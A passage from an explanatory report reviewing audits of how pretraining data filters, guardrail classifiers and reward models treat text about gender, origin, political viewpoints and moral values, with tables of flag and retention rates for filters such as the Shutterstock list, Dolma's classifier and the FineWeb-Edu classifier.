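The researchers then rebuilt seven filters whose methods were public and ran them on English pages from an August 2024 crawl. They drew five samples of about 103,000 pages each and searched them for the names of people listed in a database of 10.8 million entries, derived mainly from Wikidata. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of these people. The researchers used the database to divide them by gender and by origin, either Western or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

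| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
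| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters removed the largest share of mentions from a group of women, and for four of them that group was Western women. The researchers call this a systematic bias, but its size varies widely between filters. With Perspective API, the gap between Western women and men is about five mentions per sample. Dolma's classifier and profanity-check removed mentions of women two to four times as often as mentions of men.

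Because these filters remove so little, they barely change the make-up of the data. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages raises their share to 24.7%, a change about ten times as large in the opposite direction. A developer who checked only the harm filter would misjudge how the whole process affected mentions of women.

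The occupations of the people removed help explain the gap. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that occupation was not among the five most common before filtering. Among post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five removed occupations. For men, the removed occupations largely matched the original ones. Much of the women's loss may therefore come from sexual material that the developers wanted to remove.

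The word lists also produced crude errors. One of the five most frequent matches from the Hatebase list was "married to", a phrase common in biographies. "Dick", a common nickname for Richard, was among the top five for the Shutterstock list. The classifiers avoid errors this simple, but they disagree with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

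Quality classifiers could not replace harm filters. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a harm filter had flagged (the paper's text gives 93.5%). The classifier based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged text therefore made up a larger share of the data after either classifier was applied. Some of that text was harmless, given how the word lists work, but a high quality score does not mean that a text is safe.

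### Filters and guardrails compared on the same sentences

People's names are only a small part of how texts refer to groups. In a more detailed audit from June 2026, researchers tested four pretraining filters and three guardrail models on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a language model adapted to detect hate speech. The guardrails, which screen the questions put to a deployed assistant and its answers, were Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

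| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
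| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. Hatebase flagged sentences about cisgender people more often, because its slurs target groups other than transgender people. Dolma's classifier and HateBERT flagged both kinds of sentences at nearly the same rate. Whether filtering disproportionately removes text about transgender people therefore depends on which filter a developer uses.

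A ratio of flag rates can understate the imbalance in the text that remains. The Shutterstock list would keep 51.5% of the cisgender mentions and 23.2% of the transgender ones. If both were equally common before filtering, transgender mentions would be less than half as common as cisgender ones afterwards.

The table also shows the minimum disagreement between systems. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5%, so the two must have differed on at least 56% of them. Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard differed on at least 30%, even though they do the same job. Flags were strongly associated with blocklist words, and the systems often missed private information and explicit hate speech.

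The absolute rates are not reliable estimates for the web as a whole. The Shutterstock list flagged nearly half of the sentences about cisgender people in the newer audit but removed at most 4.2% of the mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, which used people notable enough for a Wikidata entry. Words for gender also occur in pornography and escort advertisements, which probably raised the rates in the newer audit.

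### The Central American figure

In the most extreme result, three of the seven systems flagged more than 95% of the sentences that mention Central America. By contrast, Llama-Guard flagged 6.5% of those about Western Europe.

The group must contain at least roughly 400 sentences, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, and a single flagged sentence in a smaller group would round to 0.3% or more. With that many sentences, chance alone cannot explain such a large gap.

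Repeated text might explain these rates. A word list can flag 99.3% of a group's sentences only if nearly all of them contain a listed word, and the most frequent matches on the Shutterstock list are sexual. Ordinary writing about Guatemala's elections or Panama's canal would not produce that pattern. It would also be unlikely to produce such extreme rates across so many systems. Hatebase and HateBERT flagged almost nothing, while the Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard flagged almost everything. Copies of a few advertisements or page templates would produce both the sexual matches and the extreme rates, because each system would classify every copy the same way.

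The flag rates cannot prove that the sentences are mostly copies, but a count of distinct passages would settle it. If they are, the significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat each copy as independent. For now, the figure is weak evidence about how filters treat other writing on Central America.

### Text about a group and text by it

Text that mentions a group may come from its members, its opponents, a journalist or an advertiser. Both studies co-authored by Stranisci measure mentions of groups, as do the counts of identity words in C4. Only Dodge and colleagues, in their dialect comparison, try to identify text written by a group's members, and their dialect labels are unreliable.

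A filter can flag sentences about one group more often than sentences about another even if it wrongly flags harmless sentences about both at the same rate. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 10% of the sentences about one group are harmful, the filter flags 17% of them. If 30% of the sentences about another group are harmful, because that group attracts more abuse or more pornography, the filter flags 31%. The second rate is 1.8 times the first, as large as any of the gaps for transgender mentions.

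A gap in flag rates does not by itself show that a filter silences anyone. Auditors need to compare how often the filter flags harmless sentences about each group, which requires a person to judge whether each sentence is harmful. To find out whether the filter removes a group's own writing, they would also need to know who wrote the text. If a filter deleted a thousand insults aimed at transgender people and ten essays by transgender people, auditors who only counted mentions would record 1,010 losses of the same kind.

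### The case for removal

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a prompted GPT-4o model to label a million pages from each of three collections. They distinguished "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, such as news reports or guides to addiction recovery, which discuss it neutrally.

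| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Topical pages for each toxic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 2.7 |

In a collection of a billion pages, 3.9% is 39 million, some of which describe methods of suicide or fraud. Mendu and colleagues also gave six base models 10,376 snippets from the web, cut off at the point where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. About 27% of the resulting texts were toxic, and the share rose to 76% when the snippet was already toxic. The test shows that base models readily continue harmful text, but the researchers did not train a model on filtered data, so it doesn't measure how much filtering would help.

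Mendu and colleagues' results show that a filter that could not tell promoting harm from discussing it would delete nearly three topical pages from FineWeb for each toxic one. They built a classifier, HarmFormer, to make this distinction. Across all kinds of harm, 88% of the pages it marked as toxic were also labeled toxic by GPT-4o. For hate and violence, only 59% were, and it missed more than half of the toxic pages. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. Records of persecution have to describe the persecution, so they are among the texts such a filter is most likely to misclassify.

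### What human annotators would keep

The June 2026 audit compared the systems' decisions with human ones. Two interns judged 500 of the sentences and gave reasons. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the pretraining filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The researchers grouped the reasons on each side.

| Subject | Reason to remove (sentences) | Reason to keep (sentences) |
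|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities (41) | Makes sex workers visible (22) |
| Race | Objectifies people by race (32) | Represents the group (37) |
| Politics | Slanted framing (17) | Political viewpoint (54) |
| Risk | Soft invitation to risky behaviour (35) | Practical information (76) |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination (14) | First-person testimony (16) |

Some errors are clear, such as when Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, which an annotator would have kept as health information. Other cases depend on the reader's values. An advertisement for webcam performers and another for call girls in Hyderabad both passed all four filters and failed all three guardrails. The annotators marked the webcam advertisement for removal because it objectifies women, but marked the Hyderabad one to be kept because sex workers might otherwise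 go unrepresented.

The political sentences matter most for value-laden data. One accused the US Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. The annotators would have kept it as a political viewpoint, though someone else could have called it slanted framing, which was the reason given for removing 17 other sentences. A developer who used a guardrail to clean a collection of political argument could lose some positions because of how their supporters usually phrase them.

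The figure of 88.5% is probably too high for everyday filtering. The researchers over-sampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which left fewer of the blatant cases that every system flags. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so another pair might have produced a noticeably different figure. The researchers want a more diverse group of annotators in future work.

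Sentences are also hard to judge in isolation. A slur looks the same in an attack and in a victim's account of it, so a reader needs the surrounding page to tell them apart. One sentence marked as racial objectification is an escort's offer to "a courteous, respectful man" and mentions no race. Filters also differ in how much they delete. C4's rule discarded a whole page for one word, while Dolma's classifier removes only the offending sentence, which could take the quotation out of a testimony and keep the commentary.

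### How much harm is tolerable

Let p be the probability that a flagged text really is harmful, H the cost of keeping a harmful text, and L the cost of losing a harmless one. Removing the text is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × L.

If the annotators were right that 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged were harmless, then the harmful share, p, is 0.115. Removal is then worthwhile only if the harm of keeping a harmful sentence, H, is at least 7.7 times the loss from removing a harmless one, L. Using Mendu and colleagues' figures for FineWeb, the ratio would have to be at least 2.7 for a filter that flagged every toxic and topical page. Audits can estimate p but not H or L, which depend on how someone weighs a reader's exposure to abuse against a community's absence from the data.

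Even p, the share of text that is harmful, depends on a prior judgment about what counts as harm. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found toxic language in 0.01% of C4's documents with a word-based method, while a classifier found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75%. Mendu and colleagues' figure for C4 is 2.1%. The word-based figure is unsurprisingly low, since C4's makers had already filtered by words, but the two higher figures come from different definitions of toxicity as well as different tools. Soldaini and colleagues note that such definitions vary with the social identities of the people who build a dataset, and that annotators' beliefs affect what they label as toxic. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page recommending head massages, which may offend readers in cultures that regard the head as sacred. Their categories don't cover this kind of offense.

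Developers may choose a filter's threshold based on how much text they need. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for their harm classifiers. The strict one removed 29.1–34.9% of the web text and generally produced better scores on standard tests, while the permissive one removed 5.5–7.3%. The team chose the permissive threshold because they needed enough text to reach their target size, and planned to use stricter ones once they had more.

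Developers can avoid part of the choice by rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that this reduces harmful content, but the rewriter then determines what the new text says. L is likely to be higher for a collection meant to teach a model values than for ordinary web text. Such a collection needs arguments about abortion, accounts of war crimes and religious teaching on sex, which are also likely to contain the words and subjects that trigger harm filters.

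## What classifiers trained on a language model's ratings prefer

A classifier trained on a language model's ratings applies a less visible standard than a harm filter's word list or definition of harm. That standard depends partly on the wording of the rating prompt and partly on how the model interpreted it. The best-documented example is the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024.

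### How Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) filtered FineWeb for educational value. FineWeb is 15 trillion tokens of English web text that had already passed handwritten rules and deduplication. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rated 460,000 of the pages from 0 to 5. A small existing model turned each page into a list of numbers, and the researchers fitted a linear regression on 410,000 of the rated pages to predict Llama's rating from that list. They then scored all of FineWeb, rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept every page with a 3 or more. On the 50,000 rated pages held back from fitting, the regression's decisions to keep or discard a page matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82 out of 100.

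The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, puts the share removed at about 92%. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 8.3% of FineWeb's tokens from before 2022 reach the threshold, compared with 9.7% of those from 2022 onward. Hugging Face deduplicated each web crawl separately, so a page that passes the filter can appear many times. *Nemotron-CC* estimates that only 0.2 trillion of the 1.3 trillion tokens are unique.

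Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold by training small models on data filtered at different levels and comparing their test scores. A threshold of 3 gave the best balance between tests of school knowledge and other tests. It raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A looser version of the dataset, with a threshold of 2, has 5.4 trillion tokens. Raising the threshold by one point on Llama's scale therefore removes about 4 trillion tokens.

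### What earns a page its points

The prompt awards points one at a time. A page earns the first point for giving some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It can earn the second even if it is disorganised or superficial. To stay in the dataset, it needs the third point, which requires text that is "appropriate for educational use and introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style", with a textbook chapter given as an example. The fifth is for pages "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". The researchers aimed the prompt at primary and middle-school level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

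The prompt doesn't mention politics, religion or morality, and it has no criterion for fairness or truth. Two of its criteria could still affect value-laden text. The first is relevance to a school curriculum. Countries differ in which moral questions their schools teach and which they avoid, but the prompt names no country, so the choice of curriculum was left to Llama. The second is similarity to a textbook, which favours explanation. A textbook usually describes what believers or campaigners think, whereas a sermon or a plea tries to persuade the reader. A clear, well-organised sermon may therefore earn only two points.

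### A hidden choice of topics and formats

Penedo and colleagues sorted 50,000 texts from each dataset into clusters to check how the filter changed the mix of subjects. Filtering increased the share of texts in clusters about education and about history, culture and politics, and reduced the share in clusters about business, finance and law, about entertainment, and about travel and real estate.

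*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics (what a page is about) and, independently, into 24 formats (what kind of page it is). It then selected the 30 billion tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored highest and, separately, the 30 billion that the DataComp-LM classifier scored highest. The DataComp-LM classifier's reference texts are synthetic answers and Reddit explanations. Each filter kept about 15% of the pool, and the make-up of each selection gives an approximate retention rate for each category.

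| Category | Share of the pool | FineWeb-Edu classifier keeps | DataComp-LM classifier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formats** | | | |
| Knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia entries | 3.6% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 54% | 27% |
| Essays, memoirs and other professional non-fiction | 6.6% | 31% | 25% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 11% | 17% |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 10% | 43% |
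| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 10% | 31% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 8% | 22% |
| **Topics** | | | |
| Religion | 4.8% | 25% | 18% |
| Literature, including philosophy | 4.9% | 18% | 24% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 16% | 24% |
| Social life, including family and friendship | 4.8% | 4% | 14% |

A filter that ignored topic and format would keep 15% of every category. The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept knowledge articles at about eight times the rate of comments. It kept religious text at an above-average rate but removed most text about family, friendship and relationships, where people exchange much of their everyday moral advice. The DataComp-LM classifier kept comments, transcripts and creative writing at above-average rates, so these losses depend on how a developer defines quality.

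Wettig and colleagues then tested how much of the filter's benefit comes from this change in the mix. They matched the FineWeb-Edu selection's proportions of topics and formats but picked texts at random within each category. A model trained on these texts achieved 84% of the real filter's average gain across nine tests, so most of the benefit of choosing "educational" pages on these tests came from favoring certain topics and formats. The same procedure recovered only 35% of the gain from the DataComp-LM classifier.

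The most useful mix also depended on the test, so a developer who picks a test is also partly choosing the topics. For MMLU, the researchers' method recommended more than six times the usual share of science and technology. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it recommended nearly three times the usual share of pages about homes and hobbies.

The classifier evidently also selects strongly within categories. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On ordinary web text, the model trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection had a perplexity of 14.7, compared with 12.9 for the model trained on the random imitation and 12.1 for one trained on unselected text. The classifier might keep some kinds of religious page and drop others, and the 25% figure for religion would not show this.

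Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu improved prediction of Wikipedia's articles on religion, lowering perplexity from 12.6 to 11.3, but worsened prediction of Reddit posts, raising it from 23.8 to 29.9. Perplexity also rose from 247 to 575 for tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 for tweets in White-aligned English. Since it rose for both, much of the damage probably comes from the loss of informal writing in general, but the larger increase for African American English suggests an additional loss for that variety.

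### Rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia

If a filter responds to style, rewriting a page should change its score even when the information stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 texts from FineWeb. They instructed a language model to rewrite each text in the style of a Wikipedia article while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers, trained on other language models' ratings, rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

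The rewrite moved about 6% or 7% of the texts from rejected to accepted at the usual threshold of 3 (the paper gives both figures for FineWeb-Edu). That is a large change for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of its input. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined, including books and literature.

Some of the increase may be deserved. The prompt's criteria include clear organisation, and removing clutter from a page can make it more useful in a classroom. The language model may also have added or lost information, and the researchers acknowledge that their rewrites contain errors. The experiment shows that presentation affects the score, but it doesn't show how often the higher score is wrong. Even when a rewrite of value-laden text deserves its higher score, it can lose the writer's perspective. For example, rewriting a woman's account of leaving her church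 as an encyclopedia entry could keep every fact but remove her own judgment of what happened.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the ratings. Master's students, three per page, rated 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt and gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 70B did. The researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Such a gap would make the fixed threshold too lenient, but it would change the ranking only if Llama overrated some kinds of text more than others.

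### What the score measures

A classifier with a reference set gives high scores to text that is common in that set and rare on the web. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has no reference set. An ideal regression on ratings would instead give

score(x) = the average rating Llama gives to texts that look like x,

where "look like" means that the small model produces a similar list of numbers for them. How common such texts are on the web doesn't enter this formula, but Llama's tastes do. Suppose Llama gives sermons an average of 2 and articles explaining sermons an average of 3.5. If the classifier can tell the two kinds apart and learns nothing finer, it will remove every sermon and keep every article. Better training would make the classifier reproduce Llama's preference more faithfully.

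Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that the small model is also limited to 512 tokens of input, which is roughly a page of print. Unless the developer splits a long document into pieces, only the opening affects its score. An argument that begins with an anecdote and states its principles later may therefore be scored as an anecdote.

Nait Saada and colleagues asked whether classifier scores behave like a measure of quality. They reasoned that a model trained on clean text should learn efficiently enough to predict even messy text better than a model trained on the messy text. They tested this by shuffling the tokens in some documents and varying the share of shuffled documents. Training on cleaner data mostly did improve prediction of the messier data. The pattern disappeared when they instead ranked ordinary web text by classifier score.

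They concluded that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject, and that this kind of filtering should be seen only as a way to match training data to the usual tests. Their experiments used classifiers with reference sets, so applying the conclusion to FineWeb-Edu is an extrapolation. Wettig and colleagues' random imitation makes that extrapolation more plausible, because it captured most of the benefit while ignoring the quality of individual pages.

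Test scores can also overstate a filter's quality if test questions have leaked onto the web. *Gaperon* mixed 35 test questions into web data and compared how several classifiers ranked them. The DataComp-LM classifier put them near the top, so keeping only the top 5% of documents would make such questions about 20 times as common in the training data. Gaperon's own classifier, trained on a language model's ratings, did not noticeably favour them. Leaks may matter little in practice, though. *Nemotron-CC* cites an analysis by the DataComp-LM team in which the MMLU score rose after they removed leaked questions.

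### Combining classifiers

The FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers share only 368 of their top 1,000 web domains, and *Nemotron-CC* found even less overlap between the individual pages they select. Of the 11.4 million documents in one web crawl that at least one classifier marked as high quality, both selected only 1.15 million, or 10%. The DataComp-LM classifier rejected 78% of the documents that the FineWeb-Edu classifier selected. FineWeb-Edu's top domains included Britannica and several dictionaries, while DataComp-LM's included the blogging site LiveJournal and a large archive of fan fiction.

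NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* used such disagreement to keep more text. It ranked every document with three classifiers, divided each ranking into 20 equal groups, and gave each document its best position from any of the three, so one strong score was enough. The classifiers marked 9%, 11% and 14% of tokens as high quality separately, and 25% together. A model trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 on ten tests, slightly above the 58.0 to 58.4 achieved with each classifier alone.

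Combining classifiers helps a text only if at least one of them scores it highly. Two of NVIDIA's three classifiers were trained on ratings of educational value, used the same 460,000 sample pages as FineWeb-Edu, and process pages with the same small model. These two also responded most strongly to Wikipedia style. If classifiers of this kind all rank a page of testimony low, adding a third would help it little, whereas adding one that scores pages differently, such as DataComp-LM's, would help more.

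NVIDIA also had a language model rewrite the lowest-ranked pages in the style of Wikipedia. This can keep information that a filter would have discarded, but it replaces the writer's voice. The team did not check whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals, and it lists a possible loss of diversity among the risks that need more study.

As a more direct remedy, Wettig and colleagues set a quota for each combination of topic and format and used the classifier only to choose texts within each quota. This raised FineWeb-Edu's average test score from 54.2 to 56.2. Because they had tuned the quotas to MMLU and HellaSwag, transcripts fell from 2.5% of the pool to a target of 0.1%, and creative writing from 1.9% to 0.3%. A developer could instead set quotas to preserve a range of formats, though a quota for religion could still fill up with pages from a single tradition.

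### What is known about viewpoints

*QuRating* (2024) selects text using a language model's judgments of several qualities, and it includes one of the few audits of social bias in such filters. Its researchers applied their method to the websites from *AboutMe*, where owners describe themselves, and selected 10% of the pages. Retention rates ranged from about 6% for women's fashion to 18% for university research, depending on the subject and the quality they selected for. They describe these rates as slightly more balanced than those of the older filters that Lucy and colleagues tested.

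However, the comparison doesn't show that ratings are fairer. *QuRating* chose pages partly at random, so low-scoring pages had some chance of being kept, while Lucy and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring pages. Randomness alone would make retention rates more equal. The audit also grouped pages by subject, occupation and region, without recording what their writers believed.

Penedo and colleagues counted words for religions and looked at which other words appeared in the same documents. In FineWeb, "jewish" was strongly associated with "singles" and "dating", which suggests that the dataset contained many pages from dating sites. Associations in FineWeb-Edu had less to do with intimacy and more to do with history and health. "Man" was associated with "war" and "king", and "woman" with "pregnancy" and "cancer". Filtering therefore changed the contexts in which groups appeared, probably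 for the better in the case of dating advertisements. Word associations can't show whether a page defends a belief, attacks it or describes it neutrally.

The most detailed evidence on opinions is about politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 190,000 and 315,000 documents from each of six open datasets and used Llama 3.1 70B to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

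| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| Dolma mix | most of OLMo 2's pretraining | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino mix | the last tenth of OLMo 2's pretraining | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.1 |
| Instruction data | teaching OLMo 2 to answer users | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.8 |
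| Preference data | teaching OLMo 2 which answers people prefer | 1.8% | 0.3% | 6.3 |

The labels may exaggerate the imbalance. On a test set of news articles, the classifier mislabeled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Since about 95% of the pretraining documents are neutral, such errors could produce much of the ratio in the table. But a separate check of documents from news outlets of known leaning also found more left-leaning material. In the three collections checked, between 59% and 65% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets, after a correction for the larger number of left-leaning outlets on the researchers' list.

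Ceron and colleagues also measured how often documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as restricting migration. The pattern was nearly the same in every pretraining collection, with correlations of at least 0.97. They concluded that curation has little effect on the overall political make-up of the data. The models' positions resembled those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.87, though this doesn't prove that the data caused the models' positions.

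The similarity between collections is weak evidence that filters are neutral, because all of these collections had already been filtered in some way, and they would still resemble one another if the filters excluded similar views. The most useful comparison is between the Dolma mix and the more strictly filtered Dolmino mix, although the two also differ in their mix of sources.

The ratio of left to right changed little between the Dolma and Dolmino mixes, but the sources changed a lot. Among the most common sources of right-leaning documents, the share from news outlets fell from 7% in Dolma to 1% in Dolmino, while the share from blogs rose from 17% to 21%. On the left, the share from news outlets rose from 11% to 14%. Traditional conservative publications such as *National Review* and *The Spectator* appear in Dolma. In Dolmino, two of the most prominent right-leaning sources are the Institute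 for Creation Research and Conservapedia, both fundamentalist Christian. A model trained on Dolmino would get about as much right-leaning text, but much of it would represent a different kind of conservatism, a change that counts of left and right documents don't measure.

No published audit appears to have compared the moral, religious or political viewpoints in one collection before and after applying a filter trained on a language model's ratings.

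### From lost formats to lost perspectives

The retention rates for formats suggest that filtering removes more of some perspectives than others, but this is an inference. The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept only 8% of the format that includes forum arguments. Wettig and colleagues have no category for sermons or testimony. A transcribed sermon would probably count as a transcript of speech, a format with a 10% retention rate, and testimony on a personal website would probably count as a blog, with a rate of 11%. If a professional writer told the same life story in a memoir, it would fall in a category with a rate of 31%.

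Suppose two moral traditions each have 1,000 texts of equal length in a pool. The first tradition's texts are half comments and half personal blogs, while the second's are half knowledge articles and half professional non-fiction. At the rates above, about 95 texts from the first tradition and 470 from the second pass the filter, so the first tradition's share of the texts falls from half to about a sixth. This can happen even if the beliefs expressed in the texts have no effect on the filter's ratings.

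The example assumes that the traditions differ in the formats they use and that the filter treats texts within a format alike, whatever their views. Real traditions use many formats, and an encyclopedia article may preserve the main claims of a tradition whose own writing has been filtered out. The high retention rate for religion suggests that plenty of text about religious belief survives, but it doesn't measure how much of that text was written by believers explaining why they believe and how much by outsiders describing them.

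Researchers could test the inference directly, since FineWeb and the FineWeb-Edu classifier are public. They could collect blog posts that argue for and against divorce, have people label each writer's position and reasons, and compare how often the classifier retains each group. Repeating the test with essays and sermons would separate the effect of a writer's view from the effect of the text's form.

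## What reward models favour when values are at stake

Reward models are easier to examine than filtered web collections because researchers can write the texts themselves, change one feature at a time and compare the scores. They have done this with single words, survey answers, dialects and political statements, mostly using open reward models from 2023 and 2024.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

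The most thorough of these methods is exhaustive token search. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2. This produced a complete ranking for each model, so the researchers did not have to guess in advance which words might matter. All ten models had done well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

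The rankings differed a great deal, even between two models from the same developer. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

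The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. If the reward models had placed everything on one scale from good to bad, one ranking would have been roughly the reverse of the other. When the question was about the best thing, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Raters normally say which response is better, never which is worse, and the researchers suspect this makes reward models less precise about bad answers.

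Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers allowed for this, the effect remained in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A filter with this tendency could favour familiar moral vocabulary over terms from a small tradition.

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices. Agreement between a reward model and the visitors averaged 0.29, on a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Agreement between two reward models averaged 0.55, so they ordered more than a fifth of all pairs differently. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "sports bra" in one, and the book *Gödel,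 Escher, Bach* in another. A developer who replaces one highly rated reward model with another may therefore select quite different texts.

### Low scores for identity groups

Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" about 203rd among some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the one-word search, a Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores, below "jihadists". In a search for short token sequences that scored poorly under one Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question.

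A low score for a group's name on both questions suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group. If the model had learned that the group was bad, the name should have scored well as an answer to the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues think the cause may be training against harmful responses, because the responses that raters reject often name identity groups. A reward model with such a penalty could mark down a memoir about abuse as well as abusive text, as some harm filters do.

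The evidence for this is limited. A group of people is an odd answer to either question, which may partly explain a low score. EloEverything's visitors also saw pictures and are not a representative sample of the public. The study did not test whether an essay by or about members of these groups would score low.

### Values inherited from the base model

The first study could not determine whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from the base models. Gemma-based models held three of the top five places on the leaderboard, so the effect of the base model was hard to separate from that of general performance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated the question directly.

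The researchers tested ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The answers were words from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("family", "friendship"). The other covers five moral foundations: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The table shows which family of reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

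| Kind of word | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

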